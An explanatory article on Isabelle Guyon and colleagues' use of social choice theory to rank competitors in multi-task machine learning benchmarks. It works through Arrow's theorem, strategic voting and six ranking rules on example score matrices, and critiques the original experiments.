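# Isabelle Guyon on ranking competitors with social choice theory

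## Why a benchmark with many tasks is like an election

Isabelle Guyon is a machine learning researcher who has spent much of her career organizing competitions that score teams' algorithms on common tasks. She is a professor at Université Paris-Saclay and in 2011 founded ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs such competitions, according to the BBVA Foundation's short biography *Isabelle Guyon*. Since 2015, the university has also led the CodaLab community under her direction. CodaLab is an open-source platform for hosting competitions, and its second version is called Codabench.

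A competition with one task has an obvious winner, but one with thirty tasks produces thirty rankings, which seldom agree, and the organizers have to combine them into one. Usually they average the scores or the places. In the short 2021 conference paper *Judging competitions and benchmarks*, Adrien Pavao, Michael Vaccaro and Isabelle Guyon treated this step as an election and applied social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Voting theorists had long known that every method of combining rankings has some defect. The three researchers asked whether some methods nonetheless strike a good compromise on real competition data.

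### The score matrix

The algorithms are the candidates and the tasks are the judges. With n candidates and m judges, the results fill a score matrix of n rows and m columns, which is simply the leaderboard of a competition with several tasks. Here is a small one, with three candidates and four tasks, where higher scores are better:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
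| c2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The same scoring procedure must apply to all candidates on a given task, but different tasks may use different procedures. For example, one column can hold classification accuracies and the next a measure of how well a regression fits.

A ranking function takes the whole matrix and returns one overall score per candidate. A second step turns those scores into places. A candidate's place is 1, plus the number of candidates with a higher score, plus one half for every other candidate with the same score. Two candidates who share the top score both get place 1.5, and the three candidates tied on task 4 above all get place 2.

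Ranking functions differ in how much of the matrix they use. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, separate cardinal systems, which combine the numerical scores, from ordinal ones, which combine only the rankings on each task. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, give an exact definition. In effect, a rule is ordinal if any two score matrices with the same ranking on every task produce the same overall ranking; any other rule is cardinal. Suppose c1 improves from 0.8 to 0.99 on task 1. It was already first on that task, so the overall ranking stays the same under any ordinal rule, but c1's mean score rises from 0.625 to about 0.67. Of the six rules in the 2021 paper, Average Rank, Success Rate and Copeland's method are ordinal, and Mean, Median and Relative Difference are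 cardinal.

### Choosing a winner is a learning problem

A benchmark differs from an election in one way that shapes the whole paper. A mayor governs the people who voted, but nobody needs the winning algorithm for the datasets used to choose it, because the organizers already have those answers. They want to know which algorithm to use on the next dataset, which nobody has seen yet.

Guyon set out this view in *Machine Learning Competitions*, the slides of a talk prepared with Pavao and Zhengying Liu. They argue that challenges aim to recommend algorithms, and that recommending algorithms is a meta-learning problem, which means learning from results on earlier tasks what will work on later ones. "Hence challenges perform meta-learning", they conclude. The final phase of a competition tests the participants, but Guyon, Pavao and Liu call it a training phase for the organizers, who use it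 to pick a winner and can overfit just as a participant can.

On this view the tasks are a sample from a larger population, so the organizers can test a ranking in a way that ordinary elections don't allow. They can rank the candidates on some of the tasks and check whether the ranking predicts the results on the rest. Pavao and colleagues follow Pavel Brazdil and Carlos Soares here, who in 2000 compared ranking methods for selecting classification algorithms. The view fits best in competitions on automated machine learning (AutoML), where the entries are programs that must train a model on unfamiliar data without human help. It fits less well where the organizers used whatever datasets were at hand, because then it is unclear what population the tasks represent.

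### Majorities that run in a circle

The small matrix has no majority winner, because each candidate loses more tasks than it wins against one of the others. c1 scores higher than c2 on tasks 1 and 3, lower on task 2, and the same on task 4, so it beats c2 by two tasks to one. c2 beats c3 by the same count, winning tasks 1 and 2. But c3 beats c1, winning tasks 2 and 3.

The matrix comes from *How to judge a competition*, a chapter that Pavao (spelled Pavão there) wrote alone in 2023. He uses it to show that the final ranking depends on the choice of ranking function, but does not mention the cycle. The first three tasks exactly match the pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which three voters rank three alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB.

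A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons. An election has at most one Condorcet winner and, as the matrix shows, may have none.

Cycles also occur among real language models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) analyzed results from the evaluation framework HELM on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Their voters are metrics within a subject, rather than tasks as in the 2021 paper. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Searching over triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure does not carry over to an ordinary competition, because they were looking for cycles, and metrics that trade off against each other are more likely to produce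 them than a set of similar tasks.

One way to avoid the cycle is to average places instead of counting majorities. On the small matrix, all three candidates tie with an average place of exactly 2. If c3 withdraws, c1 averages 1.375 and c2 averages 1.625, so c1 now beats c2 even though no judge has changed their order. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the requirement that the order of two candidates depend only on how the judges assess those two. Arrow's version of the condition keeps the list of candidates fixed and varies what the judges think of the others, but models come and go on a leaderboard, so people notice the version with entries and withdrawals. In the HELM data, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by average place over three metrics, with Claude-3-Opus third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2,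 which was less accurate than all fifteen, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority comparison respects IIA but can fail to give a ranking. Averaging places always gives a ranking but violates IIA. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer ordinal rule gets around this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which in the language of benchmarks come to this:

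1. The rule accepts every possible combination of task rankings, ties included (unrestricted domain).
2. It always returns a proper ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (social ordering).
3. If one candidate is strictly ahead of another on every task, it is strictly ahead overall (weak Pareto).
4. There is no single task whose strict preferences always prevail in the overall ranking, whatever happens on the other tasks (non-dictatorship).
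5. If two sets of task rankings agree, task by task, on the order of two candidates, the two overall rankings agree on the order of those candidates as well (IIA).

With three or more candidates, no rule satisfies all five.

The small matrix shows where the conflict lies, at least for rules that treat all tasks alike and all candidates alike. Without task 4, each of the three pairs has one candidate ahead on two tasks and behind on one. Under IIA, the verdict on a pair can depend only on how the tasks rank those two candidates, so all three pairs must get the same verdict. If the candidate ahead on two tasks wins, the result is a cycle, and if the other candidate wins, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. The rule therefore has to treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

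Treating a two-to-one split as a tie also fails. If three tasks give the orders ABC, CAB and ACB, then A ties with C, and C ties with B. In a proper ranking A and B must then be tied too, but A is ahead of B on all three tasks, so by weak Pareto it has to rank higher.

Arrow's proof still applies when an organizer gives the tasks unequal weight. The only kind of rule it leaves is one under which a single task decides every comparison between two competitors who are not tied on that task.

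Pavao and colleagues describe Arrow's theorem rather loosely. They write that "no known aggregation method" has all the desired properties. Their examples are that a candidate ranked first by most judges should win and that the ranking should remain stable when judges or candidates change. The theorem is stronger than their description because it covers every possible ordinal rule, but narrower because it concerns only the five conditions above, which do not include victory for a majority's favourite.

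The first condition is the easiest to doubt for a benchmark, because real tasks do not produce every logically possible combination of rankings, and good algorithms tend to do well on many tasks. Gordienko and colleagues tested HELM for a regularity called single-peakedness, which means the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Under that restriction, majority comparison gives a consistent ranking. It held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, or about 41%, which is too few for an organizer to rely on it in advance.

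### What the mean costs

Ranking candidates by their mean score seems to do what Arrow proved impossible. It works on any score matrix, cannot produce a cycle because each candidate gets a single number, respects unanimity, and does not let any single task dictate the ranking. It also satisfies a version of IIA stated for scores. A candidate's mean depends only on its own row, so adding a third candidate cannot change the order of two others.

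The mean does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and the mean uses scores. Arrow deliberately excluded such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that numerical utilities avoid an impossibility only if they can also be compared between people. For a benchmark, this means that a point on one task must be worth the same as a point on another.

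Rescaling one task in the small matrix shows how much the ranking by mean depends on that assumption. At first c1 has the best mean, 0.625, and c2 and c3 tie at 0.6. Suppose task 2 is a two-class problem on which guessing scores 0.5, and the organizers reasonably rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result still scores 1. The task 2 scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 become 0, 0.8 and 0.4. Now c2 leads with a mean of 0.575, c3 follows with 0.525, and c1 is last with 0.5, although the order of candidates on each task is unchanged. The ranking changed because stretching the scale doubled the weight of task 2, on which c1 is weak. Subtracting a constant from everyone's score on the task would not have affected the ranking.

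The problem is unavoidable in the AutoML benchmark used in the 2021 paper, which mixes balanced accuracy, for classification, with R², a measure of fit for regression. No fact about the algorithms determines how to weigh one against the other. An organizer can make the scores comparable by dividing those on each task by their spread. But the spread depends on who entered, so a weak newcomer can again change the order of two other candidates, and the mean loses the advantage of ranking any two candidates independently of the rest.

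The median requires a somewhat weaker assumption about the scales. A score of 0.7 must indicate the same level of performance on every task, but the step from 0.6 to 0.7 need not be worth the same as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. An ordinal rule requires no assumption about the scales.

### Who can vote strategically

Besides Arrow's theorem, the 2021 paper cites an impossibility result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard on a different problem, strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better outcome by misrepresenting his preferences. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that every voting system that doesn't involve chance is open to strategic voting, unless one voter is a dictator or only two outcomes are possible. This holds for ballots with scores as well as for rankings, so taking the mean of the scores doesn't prevent it.

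Pavão loosely calls Gibbard's theorem a generalization of Arrow's. Arrow's theorem can help prove Gibbard's, but Gibbard's is about incentives and needs only a winner, not a ranking, while Arrow's conditions do not involve incentives and would be incompatible even if every voter were honest.

The standard illustration uses the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their places and is equivalent to averaging those places. Three voters rank four candidates ABCD, BACD and BACD, with four points for first place down to one for last. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter pretends to think B is the worst, B drops to 9 and A wins. When someone raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, he is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

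If Gibbard's theorem is read literally, with tasks as the voters, the strategic voting it describes does not arise, because a dataset has no preferred winner and cannot misreport an accuracy. People can still manipulate the result. Gordienko and colleagues treat a developer who trains a model on the benchmark's own data as someone bribing voters, where each task used for training moves the model up in that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. Guyon and colleagues point to participants who cheat by using multiple accounts or making a great many submissions.

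Organizers can influence the result the most, because they choose the tasks. If we rank the competitors in the small matrix by average place, dropping task 1 makes c3 win, dropping task 2 makes c1 win, and dropping task 3 makes c2 win.

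## Six ranking rules worked through on one set of scores

The choice of ranking function can change the winner as easily as the choice of tasks. The small matrix is a poor place to see this, because its three candidates tie under Average Rank, Success Rate and Copeland's method alike. In the slides of a seminar talk, Pavão (2023), in *The hard problem of ranking*, used a second matrix on which the rules disagree:

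| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| c3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

c1 does well only on task 2, so the contest is between c2 and c3. c2 is ahead by 0.1 on tasks 1 and 3, the two tie on task 2, and c3 is ahead by 0.3 on task 4. In other words, c2 wins more often and c3 wins by more.

| Rule | c1 | c2 | c3 | Winner |
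|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.8 | c3 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | c2 and c3 tie |
| Average Rank (lower is better) | 2.5 | 1.625 | 1.875 | c2 |
| Success Rate | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | c2 |
| Copeland's method | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | c2 |
| Relative Difference | −0.366 | 0.176 | 0.190 | c3 |

The three ordinal rules elect c2. Two of the cardinal rules elect c3, and the third doesn't pick a winner. The last row is calculated from the formula and differs from the slides, which show −0.155, 0.138 and 0.017 beside the ranks 3, 2 and 1. The ranks are correct, but the values must be a misprint because they would put c2 first.

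### Mean and Median

The mean adds up a candidate's scores and divides by the number of tasks m. c3 leads c2 by 0.025 because its one large win, on task 4, outweighs two small losses. If c3 had scored 0.9 on that task instead of 1.0, the two would have tied, and with any lower score c2 would have won. Pavão warns about this sensitivity to extreme values, but he also describes the mean as the natural choice when the columns are repeated runs of the same experiment rather than different tasks, because it then converges to the expected score as the number of runs grows.

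The median is the middle score or, when the number of tasks is even, the average of the middle two. c2 and c3 tie because the middle two scores for both are 0.7 and 0.8. How far the other scores are from the middle doesn't affect the median, so c3's would be the same if its perfect score were 0.8, and c1's would still be 0.3 if it had scored 0.4 instead of 0.8 on task 2.

Ignoring so much of the matrix protects the median from an outlier, but it can also produce strange rankings. Pavão's slides give an example with five tasks, on which candidate A scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 and candidate B scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. A is better on four of the five tasks but loses by a median of 0.5 to 0.7. If the first two tasks are removed, A wins, even though it had beaten B on both, because its median stays at 0.5 while B's drops to 0.2.

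### Average Rank

Average Rank replaces each score with the candidate's rank on that task and averages the ranks. Candidate c2 ranks first on task 1, ties for second and third on task 2 (counted as 2.5), and ranks first on task 3 and second on task 4, so its average is (1 + 2.5 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.625. The rule counts c3's win on task 4 the same as any other win, however large it is. Because lower averages are better, their signs must be flipped before the usual step that ranks candidates from highest score to lowest.

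Pavao and colleagues mention that the ranking by average place has the smallest total Spearman distance to the rankings on the individual tasks. To compute this distance between two rankings, we take the difference between each candidate's places, square it, and add up the squares. Ranking by average place minimizes the total because the mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest sum of squared differences from them.

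The Kemeny–Young method picks the closest ranking under a different distance, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. On this matrix it also gives c2, c3, c1. Three candidates have only six possible orderings, but the 17 in the AutoML data have about 356 trillion. There are faster methods than checking every ordering, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Pavão gives the amount of computation as the reason the experiments left out Kemeny–Young.

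### Success Rate and Copeland's method

The other three rules compare candidates in pairs. Each uses a function w(u, v) to measure how well candidate u does against candidate v, and a candidate's score is the average of w over its n − 1 opponents. They differ only in how they define w.

For Success Rate, w is the fraction of tasks on which u scores strictly higher than v. Across the four tasks, c2 beats c1 on three and c3 on two, so c2's score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625.

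For each of these contests, Copeland's method sets w to 1 if u beats v on more tasks than it loses, 0.5 if the two are level, and 0 otherwise. Ramon Llull described the idea in 1299, long before it got its current name. Candidate c2 beats both of its opponents, so it is the Condorcet winner and gets the maximum score of 1. Its win over c3 by two tasks to one counts as much as its win over c1 by three to one. With n candidates the score can take only 2n − 1 values, so ties are common when there are few candidates.

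Success Rate looks like a different idea from Average Rank, but when no scores tie it is the same rule on a different scale. On any task, a candidate's place is n minus the number of candidates it beats. Averaging over the tasks gives

average place = n − (n − 1) × success rate,

so the candidate with the highest success rate has the lowest average place, and likewise all the way down the ranking.

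The equation fails when two candidates tie, because Average Rank splits the tie between them while Success Rate gives neither any credit. In the example, c2 and c3 each lose half a win on task 2, so their success rates are 0.0625 lower than the equation requires. Both lose the same amount, so the order doesn't change. Ranky, the Python package that Pavao wrote for computing such rankings, has an option to count a tie as half a win, which makes the two rules always agree.

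The difference matters most when a candidate has a copy in the ranking. Suppose A and B have each won one of two tasks, and somebody then enters an exact copy of A. A never strictly beats its copy, so its success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while B stays at 0.5 and takes the lead. Under Average Rank, all three candidates tie with an average place of 2. Pavao and colleagues write that they "see no advantage" to Success Rate, and Pavão's 2023 chapter no longer includes it.

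### What Relative Difference measures

Pavao and colleagues named and recommend the Relative Difference rule. On each task it divides the difference between two scores by their sum, (u − v)/(u + v), and w is the average over the tasks. For c2 against c3, the four values are 0.067, 0, 0.059 and −0.176. Their average is −0.013, a slight advantage for c3. Against c1, c2 gets 0.365 and c3 gets 0.368. Averaging over the two opponents gives the table's 0.176 for c2 and 0.190 for c3.

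Without the division, w would be the average of u − v, and the rule would give the same ranking as mean score, because comparing a candidate's mean with everyone else's cannot change the order of the means.

With the division, the rule compares ratios. For positive scores,

(u − v)/(u + v) = tanh(½ ln(u/v)),

which depends only on u/v. (The function tanh is close to its argument near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.) Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 therefore count the same as 0.8 and 0.4, namely 0.333, whereas 0.9 and 0.8 give only 0.059. A gap of 0.1 is worth almost six times as much on the task where everyone does badly.

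This solves part of the problem of comparing scores across tasks. Multiplying every score on a task by the same number doesn't change the ratios, so one column can hold percentages and the next fractions. But Relative Difference still depends on the scale, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratios, though it doesn't change the ranking under the mean. The rescaling of task 2 in the small matrix turned scores of 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.8 and 0.4, which raises their relative difference from 0.125 to 0.333.

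Similar rules existed before 2021. In *Zoomed Ranking*, Soares and Brazdil (2000) also averaged a pairwise measure over datasets and then over opponents, using the ratio of two algorithms' classification accuracies, adjusted for running time. In *A Comparison of Ranking Methods for Classification Algorithm Selection*, Brazdil and Soares (2000) found that accuracy ratios and average ranks both predicted results on a left-out dataset better than counts of significant wins did.

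Averaging plain ratios can make each of two competitors look better than the other. If A scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks where B scores 0.4 and 0.8, the ratios of A to B are 2 and ½. Their average is 1.25, which makes A look 25% better than B, but the ratios of B to A have the same average and make B look 25% better than A. Brazdil, Soares and Pinto da Costa (2003), in *Ranking Learning Algorithms*, avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the ratios over datasets. Relative Difference avoids it because swapping u and v only changes the sign, so the two tasks contribute ⅓ and −⅓ and cancel out.

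### Accuracies, error rates and zeros

Relative Difference treats accuracy and error rate differently, even though an accuracy of 0.99 and an error rate of 0.01 are the same result. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98 have a relative difference of 0.005, while the corresponding error rates, 0.01 and 0.02, have one of 0.33, about 66 times as large. Both views are defensible, since one algorithm makes half as many mistakes as the other, but a user who runs each a hundred times will notice only one extra failure. The organizer may never realize that choosing between accuracy and error rate determines how much this difference counts.

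In the worked example, switching from accuracies to error rates doesn't change the order, but it widens c3's lead over c2 from about 0.015 to 0.142. Nearly all of the increase comes from task 4, where c3 has no errors. When one of two scores is zero, the formula gives 1 or −1 whatever the other score is, so an error rate of zero beats 0.001 by as much as it beats 0.3. With accuracies, any score above zero beats a zero by the maximum.

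If both scores are zero, the formula is undefined and Ranky returns 0, a tie, which is sensible. It also returns 0 when the two scores cancel out, such as 0.2 and −0.2, where a tie is wrong.

Negative scores cause a bigger problem. R², the AutoML benchmark's score for regression, is negative when a model predicts worse than a constant would. If one model scores 0.1 and another scores −0.2, dividing the difference, 0.3, by the sum, −0.1, gives the better model −3, so it appears to lose heavily. If the better model scores 0.3 instead, it gets 5. Both values are far outside the range from −1 to 1 that holds for positive scores, so one such task can outweigh many ordinary ones. An organizer who wants to use the rule must first make sure that no score is negative, and every way of doing so changes the ratios.

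### The preference for steady candidates

Pavao and colleagues looked at toy examples to understand why Relative Difference behaves differently from the other rules, and they found one limit case instructive. Two identical tasks rank the candidates in one order, two more rank them in exactly the opposite order, and the scores are the places themselves. With three candidates and higher scores better, it looks like this:

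| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Relative Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.033 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.067 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.033 |

Relative Difference is the only rule that produces a winner, the candidate with the same score on every task. The other rules produce a three-way tie because all three candidates have a mean and a median of 2 and an average place of 2, and in every pair each candidate wins two tasks.

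This happens because a one-point deficit changes the relative difference more than a one-point lead does. When a scores 3 against b's 2, the relative difference is 1/5, but when a scores 1 against b's 2, it is −1/3. A candidate whose scores vary therefore falls behind a steady one with the same mean.

If lower scores are better, Ranky subtracts in the opposite order, which changes every sign, so a and c beat b. Reporting the same results differently can therefore change the winner. Suppose the scores above are accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Then b wins, but it loses if the same results are reported as error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, though by a much smaller margin of about 0.006. One of the benchmarks in the 2021 paper, Statlog, records error rates while others record accuracies, so the rule's preference could reverse between benchmarks in a single study.

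Pavao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and use it to explain why the rule's rankings change little when the tasks change, which is its main advantage in their experiments. They argue that if one task is removed from the limit case, the other rules switch to whatever most of the remaining tasks favor, while Relative Difference partly preserves its earlier result.

With three candidates, this doesn't show in the ranking. Without task 4, Relative Difference ranks them c, b, a, as all the other rules do. It does show with five candidates whose scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on each of the first two tasks and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on each of the last two. If each candidate is named by its score on task 1, the other rules rank them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 without task 4 and in the reverse order without task 1. Relative Difference ranks them 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 without task 4 and 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 without task 1. Candidate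 3, which scores 3 on every task, comes second both times, and the two rankings are less opposed than those from the other rules.

An organizer might want this in an AutoML competition, since a bad failure by an unattended program may do more harm than an excellent result does good. But Brazdil and colleagues point out that a user with enough time may try several algorithms near the top of a ranking. Someone who runs both a and c and keeps the better result gets 3 on every task, while the steady candidate, b, never gets more than 2 and so is the least useful of the three to that user.

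Stability also isn't worth much by itself, since an alphabetical list of the candidates would be perfectly stable whatever the tasks were. It matters when it comes from something the organizer cares about, and here its source depends on whether the leaderboard shows successes or mistakes.

An organizer who wants to reward steadiness can do so more directly. One way is to subtract a penalty for variation from each candidate's mean, which lets the organizer choose how much steadiness counts. Another is to rank candidates by the geometric mean of their scores. This resembles Relative Difference because, when two scores are close, their relative difference is almost exactly half the difference of their logarithms, and averaging differences of logarithms ranks candidates by geometric mean. The two rules give the same order in both the limit case, where the geometric means are 1.73, 2 and 1.73,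 and the worked example, where they are 0.336, 0.771 and 0.791. The geometric mean has the same trouble as Relative Difference with error rates and negative scores, and a single zero puts a candidate at the bottom, whereas Relative Difference would limit the loss. But like the mean, the geometric mean satisfies IIA for scores.

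## How the rules were tested and what the tests show

IIA is one of seven guarantees from voting theory that Pavao and colleagues used to compare the six rules. A rule loses a guarantee if it fails on a single possible score matrix, even one that no competition would produce, so the researchers also measured how the rules behave on actual results.

### The seven guarantees and their measured counterparts

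Two of the guarantees concern the winner. Under the majority criterion, a candidate that comes first on more than half of the tasks must win. The stronger Condorcet criterion requires a rule to rank any Condorcet winner first. Pavao and colleagues measured how often each rule does this by calculating its Condorcet rate, the share of matrices with a Condorcet winner on which the rule puts that candidate first. They also calculated the average place of each rule's winner across the tasks.

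Consistency and participation concern changes to the set of tasks. Consistency means that if the tasks are split into groups and every group gives the same ranking, all the tasks together must give it too. Participation means that if u is ahead of v on a task, removing that task can only help v against u. The measured counterparts of these properties are judge stability and generalization. Judge stability is how similar the rankings remain when the set of tasks changes, and generalization is how well a ranking made on some tasks agrees with the rankings on others.

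The remaining guarantees concern changes to the set of candidates. They include IIA and a weaker version, local IIA, which requires candidates in consecutive places to keep their order if everyone else leaves. Independence of clones requires that adding or removing copies of a candidate not change the order of the others. Candidate stability measures how similar the rankings remain when the set changes.

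| Rule | Majority | Condorcet | Consistency | Participation | IIA | Local IIA | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Median | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Average Rank | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Success Rate | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Copeland's method | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Relative Difference | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

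These entries follow from the definitions, using the version of IIA for scores and assuming all scores are positive. No rule has guarantees in all three groups. The Mean has the most, but its last three are effectively one guarantee, because if the order of two candidates never depends on anyone else, copies and withdrawals can't affect it. Average Rank, Success Rate and Relative Difference have the same guarantees, yet they performed very differently in the experiments.

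### How Average Rank and the Median fail

Pavão used this matrix in his slides to show that Average Rank violates IIA:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| c2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| c3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three candidates have an average place of 2. If c3 withdraws, c1 leads with 1.33 to c2's 1.67. If a second copy of c3 enters instead, c2 leads with 2.33 and c1 falls to last with 2.67. The order of c1 and c2 therefore depends on how many times c3 is in the competition. Their order also changes under Copeland's method, because c1 beats c2, c2 beats c3 and c3 beats c1. Copeland's method ties all three candidates, puts c1 ahead of c2 when c3 withdraws, and puts c2 ahead of c1 when there are two copies of c3.

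*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) raises the same objection to critical difference diagrams, the main method for comparing many algorithms on many datasets, because they rank algorithms by their average place.

Average Rank can also reject the candidate that most tasks rank first. If three tasks rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, A comes first on most tasks, but B wins with an average rank of 1.6 to A's 1.8. Whether this is a defect is debatable, since B never ranks below second and A comes last twice. If C, which finishes last overall, withdraws, A overtakes B, so Average Rank violates local IIA as well.

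The Median satisfies neither participation nor consistency, the two guarantees about tasks. In Pavão's five-task example from the previous section, A did better than B on the first two tasks, yet A overtakes B when they are removed. This violates participation. Removing just one of them also puts A ahead, because B's median drops to 0.45, below A's 0.5. The example also violates consistency, since A has the higher median on the first two tasks and on the last three, but not on all five.

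### The data and the resampling

Pavao and colleagues ran their experiments on five benchmarks, one of which has two versions:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Algorithms | Metric | Agreement between tasks (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDL | 66 | 13 | AUC | 0.38 |
| AutoDL | 66 | 13 | ALC | 0.60 |
| AutoML | 30 | 17 | balanced accuracy or R² | 0.27 |
| OpenML | 76 | 292 | accuracy | 0.32 |
| Statlog | 22 | 24 | error rate | 0.27 |
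| Artificial | 50 | 20 | none | 0.00 |

AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes. ALC tracks AUC over time, so algorithms that learn quickly score higher. W is 1 if every task gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings don't agree at all. The two AutoDL versions have the same tasks and algorithms, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.60 comes only from the metric.

To imitate other competitions of the same kind, the researchers used the bootstrap. They drew rows or columns from the matrix at random, with replacement, until the new matrix was as large as the old one, so some rows or columns appeared several times and others not at all. For the winner's average place, the Condorcet rate and generalization, they resampled both tasks and candidates 10,000 times. Each draw left out about 36% of the tasks, which is only about eight on Statlog, and they used these as the new tasks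 for measuring generalization.

To measure stability, they resampled either the tasks or the candidates 100 times, compared all 4,950 pairs of resulting rankings, and repeated the procedure ten times. They measured the similarity between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For generalization, they also tried Kendall's τ, with similar results.

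One step in preparing the data could have distorted the results for Relative Difference. The researchers "globally standardized" every matrix except the two from AutoDL. This normally means subtracting the mean of the whole matrix from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardizing does not change the rankings the other five rules give, but it makes many scores negative, and Relative Difference needs positive ones. With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracies of 0.79 and 0.6 become 0.9 and −1, and Relative Difference gives the better algorithm −19. Unless the researchers standardized in a way that kept the scores positive, it is hard to know what Relative Difference measured on those four matrices.

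### Picking the winner

Copeland's method has a perfect Condorcet rate because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Relative Difference came close to that rate, which is more informative because its formula doesn't guarantee it. The Mean and Median did poorly on the criteria for the winner.

Judging rules by the winner's average place also necessarily favors Average Rank. That rule picks the candidate with the best average place, so no other rule can do better on the same tasks. Pavao and colleagues write that Average Rank "does not surpass" Copeland's method and Relative Difference, but on this criterion those two could at best tie with it.

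The formula for this criterion also contains a mistake. Pavao and colleagues put the average place on a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting (average place − 1)/(m − 1) from 1, where m is the number of tasks. The divisor should be n − 1, where n is the number of candidates, because the worst possible place is n. With the formula as printed, a winner that came last on every AutoML task would score 0.45 instead of 0, and on OpenML any average place worse than 76 would give a negative score. This is probably a misprint, since the formula for stability also uses m where it should have the number of resampled rankings. If the code contains the same mistake, the rules keep the same order on each benchmark, but how much each benchmark counts in the average changes.

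### Predicting new tasks

Generalization is the criterion closest to what organizers want. The Mean and Median did poorly on it too, and Average Rank did better than both. Pavao and colleagues say this is partly because rules that compare candidates with each other work better when scores are on different scales. Standardizing a whole matrix at once doesn't remove the problem of different scales, because a task with widely spread scores still counts for more. A fairer test of the Mean would have standardized each task separately.

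The way they measured generalization also suits Average Rank. Ranking candidates by their average place, as Average Rank does, gives the highest possible average Spearman correlation with a set of task rankings, at least when there are no ties. The best prediction for new tasks from the same population is therefore the order of the candidates' expected places, which Average Rank estimates. Its good result was to be expected, but it is more surprising that it did not beat Copeland's method and Relative Difference.

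The correlation also measures agreement across the whole ranking, while a user mostly cares about the top. With OpenML's 292 algorithms, swapping first and second place in an otherwise perfect prediction lowers the correlation by less than one millionth, the same as swapping the last two. A rule could therefore generalize very well by this measure and still regularly pick the wrong winner.

Brazdil and Soares had used much the same test in 2000. They left out one dataset at a time, ranked the algorithms on the others, and computed Spearman's correlation with the ranking on the dataset they had left out. Leaving out a single dataset is closer to how an organizer works, because the ranking uses nearly all the available results.

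Relative Difference did much better than every other rule on judge stability, but Pavao and colleagues do not claim a similar lead for it in generalization.

The artificial data may have exaggerated Relative Difference's advantage. Its tasks have no ranking in common, so a rule has nothing to predict, and generalization should be close to zero whichever rule we use. The other rules' rankings then depend heavily on which tasks are in the sample. Relative Difference can still order the candidates by how much their scores vary, and that order may persist from one sample to the next. Separate results for each benchmark would show how much of the lead comes from the artificial data, but the main results table gives only averages over all five.

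### Adding and removing candidates

The Mean and Median are perfectly stable when candidates change because they satisfy IIA. Among the other rules, Copeland's method was the most stable, Relative Difference was slightly behind, and Success Rate did very badly.

Copeland's method did well even though it lacks all three guarantees about candidates. As Gordienko and colleagues point out, a majority comparison between two models stays the same when other models enter or leave. If the majorities form an order without cycles or ties, Copeland's method reproduces that order whichever candidates are present. Its rankings can become unstable only when there are cycles or ties, so its high score suggests that these did not change the rankings much.

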